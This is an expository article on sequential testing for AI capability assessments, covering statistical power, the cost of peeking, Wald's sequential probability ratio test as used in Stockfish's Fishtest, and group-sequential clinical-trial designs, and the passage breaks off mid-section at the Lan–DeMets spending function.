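# Sequential testing and optimal stopping in AI capability assessments

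## Background: fixed sample sizes, error rates and the cost of looking early

In sequential testing, an evaluator examines results as they arrive and stops once there is enough evidence to make a decision. In the more familiar fixed-sample test, the evaluator chooses the number of observations beforehand, collects them all and analyses them once. According to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, Dodge and Romig had realised by 1929 that analysing data in stages was more efficient. Abraham Wald developed the idea into a general method during the Second World War, but could not publish his report until the war ended. Medical researchers later adapted the method to clinical trials, and evaluators of AI systems have begun to use it too.

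An evaluator uses a stopping rule to decide, from the results so far, whether to stop or continue testing. Optimal stopping is the problem of choosing the rule with the lowest expected total loss, counting both the trials and the wrong decisions. In AI assessment, an item is one question or task in a benchmark, and a trial is one scored run of a system on one item. An evaluator may run several trials on the same item because a language model often gives different answers to the same question.

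### A test with a fixed number of items

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model answers more than 82% of questions of some kind correctly. The evaluator cannot ask every such question, so they test the model on a sample. The null hypothesis is that the model's true accuracy is 82% or lower, and the alternative hypothesis is that it is higher. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis only if the sample score would be improbably high if the null hypothesis were true.

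A false positive, or type I error, is rejecting the null when it is true, which here means passing a model that is not good enough. Statisticians write the permitted rate of false positives as α. A false negative, or type II error, is failing to reject the null when the alternative is true. Its rate is β, and the test's power is 1 − β, the probability of passing a model that is good enough. Power always refers to a particular true accuracy, because a model at 95% is much easier to tell from the threshold than one at 83%.

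*KinyaMed* (2026), a paper on how to specify a language dataset and its evaluation set, works through this case. It uses a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. A model passes only if the lower end of the interval is above 82%, so a model whose true accuracy is exactly 82% has at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing. If the true accuracy is 86%, the test needs 710 items to have 80% power.

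A standard approximation shows where a number like that comes from. Let p₀ be the threshold and p₁ the true accuracy that the evaluator hopes to detect, and let z be the points on the normal curve that match the two error rates (1.96 for 2.5%, 0.84 for 20%). Then

n ≈ [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

With 0.82 and 0.86, the formula gives about 683 items. The figure of 710 is higher because *KinyaMed* uses exact binomial probabilities and also requires the power to hold at the next nine sample sizes. The gap between threshold and true accuracy is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the sample. Detecting a true accuracy of 84% would therefore take about 2,800 items.

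In the 710-item test, a model needs 603 correct answers to pass, or just under 85%. A score of 84% fails even though it is above the threshold, and a model with a true accuracy of 84% would pass only about 27% of the time. Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is below the threshold, but a reader who sees only "did not pass" can easily mistake it for stronger evidence.

These calculations assume that the items are independent draws from the population of interest. *KinyaMed*'s rows are not independent, because its developers generated them from a small set of seed phrases, and models tend to answer rows that share a seed alike. A thousand rows built from fifty seeds therefore give little more information than fifty independent items. The normal approximation behind many published error bars also becomes unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items, and *Don't Use the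 CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends exact or Bayesian intervals instead. "True accuracy" can refer to accuracy on a fixed set of questions or over the wider population of similar questions, a distinction that ExecutiveGov reports from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST. An evaluator who stops halfway through a benchmark needs to know which of these the remaining items would have helped to measure.

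Which error is worse depends on how the evaluator sets up the hypotheses. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats safety certification as a test whose null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at or above a tolerance. A false positive then certifies an unreliable model, which could lead a developer to deploy it, while a false negative holds back a useful one. If the null hypothesis were instead that the model lacks some dangerous ability, a false negative would be the worse error.

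### What a full run costs

Language-model evaluations still usually use fixed budgets. Pilditch (2026) observes in *Knowing When to Stop* that evaluators often test every item the same number of times, even after the estimates are precise. This mattered less when a trial was one short question and one short answer, but it is expensive with agents, which are systems that work through a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line.

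The best public accounts come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 trials, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That averages less than two dollars a trial, but the cost varies widely. HAL uses 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and other tools. HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* page lists one pass through these questions at $4.97 with DeepSeek V3 and $1,686.07 with Claude Opus 4. The project's page for OpenAI's o3, *o3 Medium (April 2025)*, lists a pass that cost $2,828.54, about $17 a question, and scored 28.48%. The same model in a different scaffold (the software that gives a model its prompts and tools) cost $136.39 and scored 32.73%.

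Costs for newer models fall in the same broad range. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun et al., 2026) reports the cost of one pass through a benchmark for three frontier models, collected in June 2026. GAIA cost $122 with GPT-5.5, $297 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $1,305 with Claude 5. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, cost between $715 and $935. A team tuning an agent may pay for dozens of passes in one development cycle.

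All of these figures are for a single trial per item, the cheapest and least reliable way to test. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that repeating the HAL evaluation eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Because more trials improve reliability but add cost, it makes sense to ask which trials evaluators could have skipped.

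Some items can be skipped without affecting the error rates. In the 710-item test above, a model that has given 108 wrong answers can no longer reach 603 right ones, so the evaluator can stop there and give the same verdict as the full test. Statisticians call this curtailment. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would reach its 108th error after about 216 items, which saves more than two thirds of the test. The evaluator can also stop once a model has 603 right answers, but this saves much less, since even a model that is right 97% of the time needs about 620 items to get there. To save more, the evaluator has to stop while the final result is still uncertain, and early looks can then raise the error rates.

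### How peeking inflates false positives

Peeking means checking a fixed-sample test repeatedly and stopping when the result looks significant. Suppose two models are equally good, and an evaluator plans to run both on 500 items and declare a winner if the p-value is below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true.) If the evaluator analyzes the results only once, at the end, 5% of such comparisons would produce a false winner.

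An evaluator might instead check the results after every 100 items, up to 500, and stop at the first p-value below 0.05. Out of 1,000 comparisons between equal models, about 50 are significant at the first check, and the evaluator stops and announces a winner in each. The other 950 continue. By chance, about 30 of them become significant at the second check, roughly 30 more at the third, 20 at the fourth and 10 at the fifth. In total, about 140 of the 1,000 comparisons have a false winner. Many of these would not have been significant at item 500 if the evaluator had continued.

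The error therefore comes from a one-sided use of chance. Each look is another opportunity to cross the line, and a crossing ends the test, whereas a failure to cross only postpones the decision. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the overall rates for equally spaced looks, each with a two-sided test at the 5% level:

| Number of looks | Overall false-positive rate |
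|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Pocock calculated these rates for a normally distributed measurement but found broadly similar results for other kinds of data, so they are a fair guide to pass/fail scores as well. Five independent tests at 5% would give a false positive 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵), compared with 14% here. The rate is lower because, as *Sequential Analysis* explains, the second analysis contains all the data from the first, so the two results are correlated.

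The result in the last row of the table arises because, as data accumulate, the estimated difference between two equal models shrinks towards zero, but so does the difference that counts as significant. After n items, the running total's typical distance from zero and the significance line's distance from zero are both proportional to √n. The total's largest distances from zero grow slightly faster, in proportion to √(n log log n), so it eventually crosses the line. This can take far more items than a 500-item benchmark contains, so the practical danger for an evaluator is an actual error rate of 15% or 25% when the stated rate is 5%.

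Repeatedly checking results inflates the false-positive rate even when the experimenter waits for a sample that seems large enough. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, examines a rule that allows stopping only when the p-value is below 0.05 and a sample-size calculator, given the effect observed so far, also indicates that the data are sufficient. Under this rule, the false-positive rate was still more than twice the nominal level at 10,000 observations. The calculator does not prevent the error because the same chance variation that produces the low p-value also produces the large observed effect.

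Switching to Bayesian probabilities does not remove this problem either for an evaluator who cares about the rate of false positives. Pilditch notes that, given the model and the prior, a Bayesian conclusion remains valid whatever rule ended the data collection. But Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a two-arm clinical trial with 20 looks that stopped once the treatment had a 97.5% posterior probability of being better. When the treatment had no effect, the trial still stopped for this reason about 13.5% of the time. The two findings are consistent because Pilditch's point concerns what to believe given the data, while the simulation measured how often a procedure raises a false alarm.

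Looking at results early is common and understandable. Pocock reported a survey of 40 cancer trials in which 34 had specified the number of patients in advance, yet 33 had examined interim results. Of the 38 trials with an answer to a question about stopping, 22 had no stopping rule. AI evaluators face much the same temptation when they can watch results live and their bill grows by the hour. Looking early is harmless if the stopping rule allows for it, either through stricter significance bounds at each planned look or through a test such as Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which suits checking after every observation.

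Trying many prompts or settings and reporting only the best result is a different problem from looking early. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) treats it as a form of p-hacking. No stopping rule fixes it, because the bias comes from choosing among finished experiments and would remain even if each had run to its full planned length.

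### Deciding, estimating and comparing

When to stop testing depends on what the evaluator is trying to learn. To decide whether a model's true success rate is above a threshold, the evaluator needs only enough evidence to place the rate on one side of it, even if the estimate is still imprecise. A model that gets 25 of 50 items right has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 64%, which is too wide for a good measurement but enough to conclude that the model does not exceed 82%. Stopping early therefore saves more test items the further a model is from the threshold.

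An evaluator who wants to publish a score needs a precise estimate whatever the score turns out to be. Pilditch therefore distinguishes rules that stop when the evidence favours one hypothesis from rules that stop when an interval is narrow enough. Estimating a pass rate to within 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 1,540 independent trials if the rate is near 50% and about 290 if it is near 95%. An evaluator who instead stops because the score is impressively high will, on average, overstate it, since lucky runs reach that point soonest.

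When two systems attempt the same items, only the items where their results differ provide evidence about which is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends planning such paired comparisons with a power calculation. If two models disagree on 20% of items and one is truly 3 points better, an evaluator needs about 1,740 items for 80% power at the two-sided 5% level. Few agent benchmarks are that large. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary between repeated trials of one task. It estimated that detecting a model upgrade would take about 21 trials of each version, while telling different agents apart on the same model would take between 39 and 113. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined 35 steps along the accuracy-cost frontiers of seven HAL benchmarks, where a more expensive agent appears to be more accurate than a cheaper one,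 and found that 27 of them are statistically unresolved.

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed benchmark records to find how soon a partial run would have led to the same pairwise conclusions as the full one. Huang allowed at most 5% errors in each direction, required the partial run to cover every group of tasks, and let no more than a quarter of comparisons end without a verdict. When the question was which agent scored higher, AppWorld, a benchmark of app-using agents, needed 15% of its tasks, tau-bench, which tests agents in conversation with users, needed 25%, and SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. SWE-bench Lite, a related set of software issues, still missed the targets at 95% because too many pairs remained unresolved, though it met them sooner when the evaluator asked for a lead of 5 or 10 points. No single fraction of tasks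 is therefore a safe stopping point for every benchmark. These percentages measure agreement with the completed benchmark, which may itself have put two nearly equal agents in the wrong order.

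## Chess engines: Wald's sequential probability ratio test in daily use

Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in 1943 at the Statistical Research Group, a wartime unit at Columbia University. *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* (Coleman) quotes the economist's account of how the problem arose. The US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs, perhaps 1,000 times. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced ordnance officer could often see much earlier that one design was plainly better. Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, the group's director of research, thought a formal test might do the same, but they could not finish the mathematics, so they took the problem to Wald. *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (Conversable Economist, 2020) quotes Wallis's recollection that Wald at first expected such tests to be less powerful than existing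 ones. Two days after their first meeting, Wald telephoned to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to construct them. He published the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the developers of virtually all top chess engines use Wald's test to decide which changes to keep. Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, has detailed public test results, so readers can check how the method performs over many decisions.

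### Deriving the test

The SPRT chooses between two hypotheses that each give an exact probability for every possible result. After each trial, the evaluator calculates how much more probable that result was under the alternative (H₁) than under the null (H₀), takes the logarithm, and adds it to a running total:

zᵢ = ln[ f₁(xᵢ) / f₀(xᵢ) ],  Sₙ = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ

Here f₁ and f₀ are the probabilities of result xᵢ under the two hypotheses, and Sₙ is the log-likelihood ratio after n trials. The evaluator accepts H₁ once Sₙ reaches ln((1−β)/α), accepts H₀ once it falls to ln(β/(1−α)), and otherwise runs another trial. *Inferring About the Average Value of Audit Errors from Sequential Ratio Tests* uses the same rule to check financial accounts.

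If the evaluator accepts H₁ whenever the likelihood ratio reaches an upper bound A, every sequence of results that ends this way is at least A times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. Together, these sequences have probability 1−β under H₁ (the test's power) and α under H₀ (the false positive rate). So 1−β is at least A times α, and A can be at most (1−β)/α. By the same reasoning, the lower bound B must be at least β/(1−α). Wald set A and B equal to these limits.

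They are inequalities because the last trial usually takes the ratio slightly past the bound, which statisticians call overshoot. The actual error rates therefore differ slightly from the chosen ones. If both are set at 5%, neither actual rate can exceed 5.3%, and their sum cannot exceed 10%. The argument covers every sequence that crosses the upper bound, at whatever trial, so the evaluator can check the results after each trial without inflating the error rate.

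Wald also found how long the test takes on average. If N is the number of trials at which it stops, then the expected total is the expected number of trials multiplied by the average change per trial:

E[S_N] = E[N] × E[z]

This is Wald's identity. Ignoring overshoot, the total at the end equals one of the two bounds, and the error rates give the probability of each. When H₁ is true, therefore,

E₁[N] ≈ [ (1−β) ln((1−β)/α) + β ln(β/(1−α)) ] / E₁[z]

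and when H₀ is true,

E₀[N] ≈ [ α ln((1−β)/α) + (1−α) ln(β/(1−α)) ] / E₀[z]

The denominators are larger when the two hypotheses predict very different results, so the test ends sooner.

### An example: 10% or 20%?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI agent succeeds at a class of tasks 10% of the time (H₀) or 20% of the time (H₁), and accepts a 5% error rate in each direction. The bounds on the log-likelihood ratio are ln(0.95/0.05) and ln(0.05/0.95), or ±2.944. A success is twice as probable under H₁, so it adds ln 2 = 0.693 to the ratio. A failure has probability 0.8 under H₁ and 0.9 under H₀, so it subtracts 0.118.

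If the agent succeeds on its first five trials, the total reaches 3.47, and the evaluator stops and accepts the 20% hypothesis. Four successes would give only 2.77, which is not enough to stop. If the agent instead fails its first 25 trials, the total falls just below −2.944, and the evaluator accepts the 10% hypothesis. A success moves the total more than a failure does because successes are rare under either hypothesis and so more informative.

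Most runs contain both successes and failures. The evaluator can plot the rule as two parallel lines on a graph of successes against trials, and stop when the number of successes after n trials is at least 3.63 + 0.145n or at most −3.63 + 0.145n. After 50 trials, the evaluator accepts the higher success rate if there are 11 or more successes and the lower rate if there are three or fewer. After 100 trials, the limits are 19 and 10.

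When the true rate is 20%, the total rises by an average of 0.0444 per trial and ends at an average of 0.95 × 2.944 − 0.05 × 2.944 = 2.65, so the test takes an average of about 2.65 / 0.0444 ≈ 60 trials. When the true rate is 10%, the total falls by an average of 0.0367 per trial, and the test takes about 72 trials. When the true rate is near 14.5%, the average change per trial is zero, so Wald's identity gives zero divided by zero. A companion formula instead divides the expected square of the final total (2.944² = 8.67) by the variance of a single step (0.0816), which gives about 106 trials.

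| True success rate | Average trials | Chance of accepting 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 0% |
| 5% | 38 | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 72 | 5% |
| 14.5% | 106 | 50% |
| 20% | 60 | 95% |
| 30% | 23 | over 99.9% |

A fixed-sample test with the same error rates needs about 133 trials whatever the true rate. On average, the SPRT saves 55% of those trials if the rate is 20%, 46% if it is 10%, and 20% in the worst case. Except in the first row, these averages ignore overshoot, so real tests take slightly longer.

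The rates of 10% and 20% mark the edges of a range within which either answer is acceptable, so the evaluator does not have to believe that the true rate is exactly one or the other. Outside that range, the risk of a wrong answer is below 5%. α and β can differ if one mistake is worse than the other.

### What the optimality theorem covers

In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, under either hypothesis, an SPRT needs no more trials on average than any other sequential or fixed-length test with error rates as low. *Testing randomness* (2019) points out that Wald's first argument for this had ignored overshoot.

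*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) traces the theorem to a Bayesian argument, which is roughly this. Each hypothesis is given a prior probability, and each trial and each kind of wrong decision is given a loss. The rule with the lowest expected total loss then depends on past results only through the likelihood ratio and continues while that ratio lies between two fixed bounds, so it is an SPRT. Conversely, for any SPRT and any prior probabilities, some set of losses makes that SPRT the rule with the lowest expected total loss. A rival test with no higher error rates therefore cannot have a lower average number of trials under any weighting of the two hypotheses, so it cannot need fewer trials on average under either one.

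The theorem applies only at the two rates in the hypotheses. If the agent's true rate is 14.5%, some other test may be faster. Finding the best test for such a rate is called the modified Kiefer–Weiss problem, which *Optimal sequential procedures with Bayes decision rules* (2008) solves alongside Wald's. In the example, the SPRT still beats the fixed test at 14.5%, but this depends on the error rates. With both error rates at 1%, the SPRT needs about 259 trials on average and the fixed test needs 265. With both at 0.1%, the SPRT needs about 584 and the fixed test 468, so an evaluator who requires very low error rates can need more trials on average with the SPRT if the true rate lies between the two hypothesized rates.

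The trials must also be independent and follow the same distribution. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) explains that the 1948 proof does not hold otherwise. An evaluator who ran five trials on one easy item could see five successes and accept the 20% rate while learning very little about the agent's performance on other tasks.

Finally, the theorem is about average test length, and an individual test can run far longer. An SPRT almost certainly ends eventually, but it has no maximum length. In the example, an agent that kept repeating a pattern of one success and six failures would lower the total by only 0.014 every seven trials, so the evaluator would need more than 1,500 trials to reach a verdict. Blass's *SPRT questions* gives the record of a Stockfish test that was still undecided after 233,707 games.

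One remedy is to cap the sample size. *A Hypothesis Test for Equality of Bayesian Network Models* suggests stopping at a reasonable fixed size and choosing whichever hypothesis the likelihood ratio then favours. But a cap changes the error rates, and *Sequential Analysis* warns that the effect is small only if the cap is very high. An evaluator who wants a guaranteed limit can use a test designed with one, such as the 2-SPRT, which Van den Bergh's *2-SPRT* recommends to chess programmers.

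A low cap on match length can leave an SPRT few chances to stop early. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate* (2026) tested chess engines written by AI coding agents, using hypotheses of −50 and +50 Elo and at most 30 games per pair. A 50-point lead on the Elo chess rating scale means an expected score of about 57%. If no games are drawn, one engine must lead by 11 wins to end such a match early. Two equal engines would take about 120 games on average to reach that lead, so most close matches would hit the cap first. The test therefore saves games mainly when one engine is far stronger.

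### Fishtest

Since 2013, Stockfish's developers have tested their changes on Fishtest, which distributes games among volunteers' computers. A developer submits a changed version, called a patch, and Fishtest plays it against the current version until an SPRT ends. The Stockfish project's *Creating my first test* tells developers never to stop a standard test by hand, except to fix a critical bug found very early.

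The engines play games in pairs, starting both from the same opening position and swapping colours for the second. The patch can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points from a pair. Fishtest uses a pentanomial model of these five outcomes, instead of counting wins, draws and losses separately, because many openings favour one side. If White wins both games, each engine scores one point and the pair gives no evidence about which is stronger, but an analysis of single games would record a win and a loss and treat them as random noise.

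Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) gives the results for a patch that changed how Stockfish prunes its search. In the first of its two tests, the patch played 89,472 games, winning 23,291, losing 22,895 and drawing the rest. If the games were independent, the total score of a pair would have a variance of 0.258. The actual variance was 0.133, so the pentanomial model roughly halved the number of games needed.

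Wald's test requires an exact probability for every outcome, but a hypothesis such as "this patch is 2 points stronger" does not specify how often each of the five pair scores should occur. Fishtest therefore uses a generalised SPRT. The Stockfish project's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* explains that this test replaces the unknown probabilities with the values that best fit the data under each hypothesis. The generalised test behaves like Wald's as the error rates approach zero, but only approximately at error rates of 5%. The developers have checked many of their formulas by simulation.

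The hypotheses are in normalised Elo, which measures a patch's advantage relative to the randomness of the results:

normalised Elo = (800 / ln 10) × t,  t = (s − ½) / σ

Here s is the patch's average score per game and σ is the standard deviation per game, calculated from the pairs. Ordinary Elo depends only on s. Dividing by σ makes the expected length of a test depend on the hypotheses and the patch's normalised strength, not on the opening book or how often the engines draw.

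The log-likelihood ratio after N games is then approximately

LLR ≈ N (t₁ − t₀) (t − (t₀ + t₁)/2)

where t₀ and t₁ are the values of t under the two hypotheses. The patch above had a normalised Elo of about 3.0 in its first test, where the hypotheses were 0 and 2. The formula gives an LLR of 2.94, which is the figure Fishtest reported when the patch passed.

A normal patch has to pass twice. The first test uses a short time control, 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move, with hypotheses of 0 and 2. The second uses 60 seconds plus 0.6, with hypotheses of 0.5 and 2.5. Patches that simplify the code face easier hypotheses of −1.75 and 0.25 at both speeds, since the developers will accept a tiny loss of strength in return for simpler code. All of these tests have α and β of 5% and a gap of 2 points, so they take similar numbers of games. The same approximation gives the following figures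 for the short test:

| True normalised Elo | Chance of passing | Average games |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | under 0.1% | 59,000 |
| 0 | 5% | 160,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 262,000 |
| 2 | 95% | 160,000 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 88,000 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 20,000 |

A fixed test with the same error rates would need about 327,000 games.

The lengths of actual tests vary as widely as the table suggests. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1359* (2025), a patch with a normalised Elo of about 13 passed a short multi-threaded test in 14,992 games. A small speed improvement in *Dev Builds » 20260218-0458* (2026) took 262,880 games. The simplification in *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) took 517,472 games and passed despite losing slightly more games than it won. Its normalised Elo was about −0.4, close to the midpoint of −0.75, where tests are slowest. In August 2026, a change in *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629*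 (2026) passed the same kind of test in 41,504 games at the short time control and 111,234 at the long one.

The short test filters out failing patches before they reach the long test, which takes most of the computing time. According to the Stockfish project's *Fishtest faq*, four short games take about two minutes on one processor core and four long games about 12. The pruning patch therefore used roughly 750 core-hours in its short test and 4,800 in its long one, which took 95,880 games.

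The filter can also reject changes that would have helped. In *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), a change that slowed the engine failed the short test after 376,800 games. It did better at longer time controls and passed a test with a longer time control than the standard long test, and the developers accepted it. The SPRT result may have been correct for fast games, but the developers cared more about slow ones.

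### When the improvement is large

When its hypotheses are suited to tiny gains, the test is slow to detect big ones. Kaufman, in *sprt and margin of error*, described an experiment in October 2013 with Komodo, another chess engine. One version searched eight plies ahead and the other seven, where a ply is one move by one player. This difference is large; the eighth ply is worth about 190 Elo in Stockfish, according to the project's *Useful data*. Kaufman used the hypotheses that Fishtest used then, −1.5 and 4.5 on the BayesElo scale. The SPRT stopped only when the deeper version had 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws, although its lead was already almost nine standard errors one win earlier.

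This happened because the test's two hypotheses were −1.5 and 4.5 points, far below a gain of 160. A win is only slightly more probable for an engine 4.5 points stronger than for one 1.5 points weaker, so each win added about 0.025 to the total and each loss subtracted about as much. The deeper version needed a lead of almost 120 wins to reach 2.94. Another member of the forum suggested hypotheses of −15 and 45. Each win would then have counted ten times as much, and a lead of about 12 would have been enough.

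Kaufman objected that programmers do not know in advance how good a change is. Gary Linscott, who created Fishtest, replied that its settings were meant for small improvements. Michel Van den Bergh, who works on Fishtest's statistics, asked why anyone would worry about a test of a few hundred games, and argued that the big savings came from recognising very small differences efficiently. His answer works well for Stockfish, where a typical test is far longer than a few hundred games, but it would work poorly for an evaluator whose trials cost several dollars each and who has little idea whether a new model will be 1 point better or 30.

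Kaufman also gave an example in which waiting was probably wise. After about 2,000 games, a patch was ahead by 13 Elo, more than three standard errors, but its LLR had reached only 2. It passed after a couple of thousand more games, and Kaufman thought its true gain was probably nearer 5 Elo.

The expected number of games in a test is proportional to 1/(gap)², where the gap is the difference between the two hypotheses, if the true strength keeps the same relative position between them. In *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference*, Van den Bergh calculated a worst-case average of about 28,000 games for the gap of 6 that Fishtest used in 2013. With the present gap, the worst-case average is about 262,000 games. Stockfish's developers accept such long tests because most remaining improvements are very small. Chessprogramming Wiki recommends hypotheses of 0 and 10 for the weakest group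 of engines, whose programmers can still expect large gains.

### Errors over thousands of patches

Fishtest runs many tests, each with a 5% error rate. If developers submitted 10,000 patches that made no difference to Stockfish's strength, about 500 would pass the short test. Only about 1.2% of those, or about six, would also pass the long test, because a neutral patch falls below that test's lower hypothesis of 0.5.

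Simplifications carry more risk. A patch that loses 0.75 points of normalised Elo is midway between the hypotheses of −1.75 and 0.25, so it passes each test half the time and both tests a quarter of the time. The developers have chosen to accept losses of this size, but many of them could add up.

Repeated attempts increase the risk further, since every variant of a useless idea has its own 5% chance of passing the short test. The Stockfish project therefore advises stopping after four or five attempts. It also lets developers combine patches that failed narrowly and test them together, but only two at a time and only if both are trivial.

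Even good patches tend to look better than they are. When a patch passes the test of 0 against 2, the LLR is always about 2.94, so the number of games alone determines the estimated gain. A patch that passes after 50,000 games shows a normalised Elo of about 4.6, and one that passes after 200,000 shows about 1.9, whatever their true strengths. The project's FAQ says that the estimates are unbiased only if one includes the patches that failed. In a forum thread called *Stockfish patches*, Uri Blass complained that the published estimates for two months added up to more than 20 Elo a month, clearly more than Stockfish's regression tests showed. (A regression test plays a fixed number of games against an older release to measure overall progress.)

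These errors have not stopped Stockfish from improving. In tests against Stockfish 17, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo and won four times as many pairs of games as it lost. According to the FAQ, harmful patches are very unlikely to get in. This is plausible for patches that cause large losses, but the arithmetic above leaves room for small ones. Stockfish can improve despite some wrong decisions, as long as the gains from good patches outweigh the losses from bad ones. An evaluator deciding whether to release one model makes a single decision, so there are no others to offset a mistake.

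### Why chess suits the method

Chess meets the test's assumptions unusually well. A short game takes half a minute of processor time, so developers can run hundreds of thousands of them. The rules determine the result, so no human or other model has to grade it. Games from different openings are close to independent, and pairing accounts for the dependence between games that share an opening. Fishtest still assumes that each of the five pair outcomes has the same probability on every volunteer's computer, and it runs a statistical check for machines whose results differ too much from the rest.

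Volunteers' machines report results every eight games, so Fishtest can stop a test soon after the LLR crosses a bound. An evaluator who receives results in a few large batches would do better to plan a small number of interim looks.

The decision is also simple, because the developers keep or drop a patch and do not need a precise estimate of its value. But the games compare Stockfish with a slightly different version of itself, starting from a particular set of openings, the testing book. The FAQ warns that patches are more likely to pass if they suit this book, and may do worse with another. Playing more games from the same book would not reveal that difference.

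Testing an AI agent to the same resolution is too expensive at present prices. It takes 160,000 trials on average to test a useless Stockfish patch, and that many agent trials would cost almost $300,000 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 each. The 10%-against-20% test would cost about $110 to $200 on average, if the evaluator could find enough independent tasks.

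## Benchmark comparisons: group-sequential designs from clinical trials

Fishtest can check a match after every few games because chess games finish quickly. In a clinical trial, patients join over months or years, their outcomes take time to appear, and a committee has to meet to review them. Medical statisticians therefore developed tests with a few planned looks at the data, which also suit an evaluator who runs a benchmark in batches.

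Wald's test never became common in medicine. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this may be because the test has no guaranteed end. A hospital cannot easily plan a trial with no maximum size. After the Second World War, Peter Armitage proposed stricter significance levels for interim analyses. Pocock thought that repeating the analysis after every death in a survival trial would be "an exhausting exercise" and recommended analyses after equal numbers of deaths. Jones and Whitehead (1979), in *Group sequential methods*, replied that newer sequential methods were less restrictive than he implied. Planned interim analyses still became the more common approach, and according to *Interim analyses and stopping rules in cancer clinical trials*, the designs of Pocock (1977) and of O'Brien and Fleming (1979) were the first that trials used extensively.

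### Three ways to share out the false positives

The evaluator in the earlier example compares two models on 500 items and tests for a difference after every 100. If each test uses the usual 5% level, about 14% of comparisons between equal models produce a false winner. A group-sequential design brings this rate back to 5% by raising the bound that the test statistic z must cross. The statistic z is one model's lead divided by the standard error of that lead, and the bound for a single test is 1.96.

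Pocock used the same bound at every look. For five equally spaced looks it is 2.413, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016. O'Brien and Fleming made the bound very high at first and let it fall. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the formulas, in which c is a constant that makes the overall error rate come out right and k is the number of the look out of K:

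Pocock: z_k = c

O'Brien–Fleming: z_k = c √(K/k)

With five looks, c is 2.413 in the first formula and 2.040 in the second. If the two models disagree on 20% of items, the bounds translate into the following leads, counted as items that only the leader got right minus items that only the other model got right:

| Items tested | Pocock bound | Lead needed | O'Brien–Fleming bound | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
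| 100 | 2.41 | 11 | 4.56 | 21 |
| 200 | 2.41 | 16 | 3.23 | 21 |
| 300 | 2.41 | 19 | 2.63 | 21 |
| 400 | 2.41 | 22 | 2.28 | 21 |
| 500 | 2.41 | 25 | 2.04 | 21 |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule in effect requires a lead of 21 items at every stage. A model can hardly reach that in the first 100 items, because the two models disagree on only about 20 of them. Pocock's rule requires a lead of only 11 at that point but 25 at item 500, where a single test would require 20. A comparison under Pocock's rule can therefore end with a lead of 22 and no winner, although the same data would have been significant if the evaluator had tested only at the end.

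A group-sequential test needs a larger maximum sample than a single test with the same power. If a single test needs 500 items for 90% power, a test with five looks needs up to about 604 with Pocock's bounds and up to about 513 with O'Brien and Fleming's. If the true difference is as large as the evaluator planned for, the average falls to about 340 items with Pocock's bounds and 375 with O'Brien and Fleming's. If the models are equal, both designs use more items on average than the single test, about 589 and 509 respectively.

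*Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that O'Brien–Fleming bounds required a similarly small increase in maximum sample size in simulated online experiments, from 500 to at most 519 with one interim look.

More looks raise Pocock's bound further, to about 2.56 for 10 looks and 2.67 for 20. Even so, few methods do better than planned looks if the evaluator can keep to a schedule. In a simulated trial with 20 looks, Sokolova and Sokolov measured 86.1% power for a group-sequential rule and 72.3% for an anytime-valid one, though the anytime-valid rule did better when monitoring was continuous.

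Both designs assume equally spaced looks, and evaluators cannot always arrange that. A batch may fail, or a provider may limit the number of requests. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets replaced the list of bounds with a spending function, which fixes how much of the 5% the evaluator may have used by the time a fraction t of the data is in. One version of theirs behaves much like Pocock's design:

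α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

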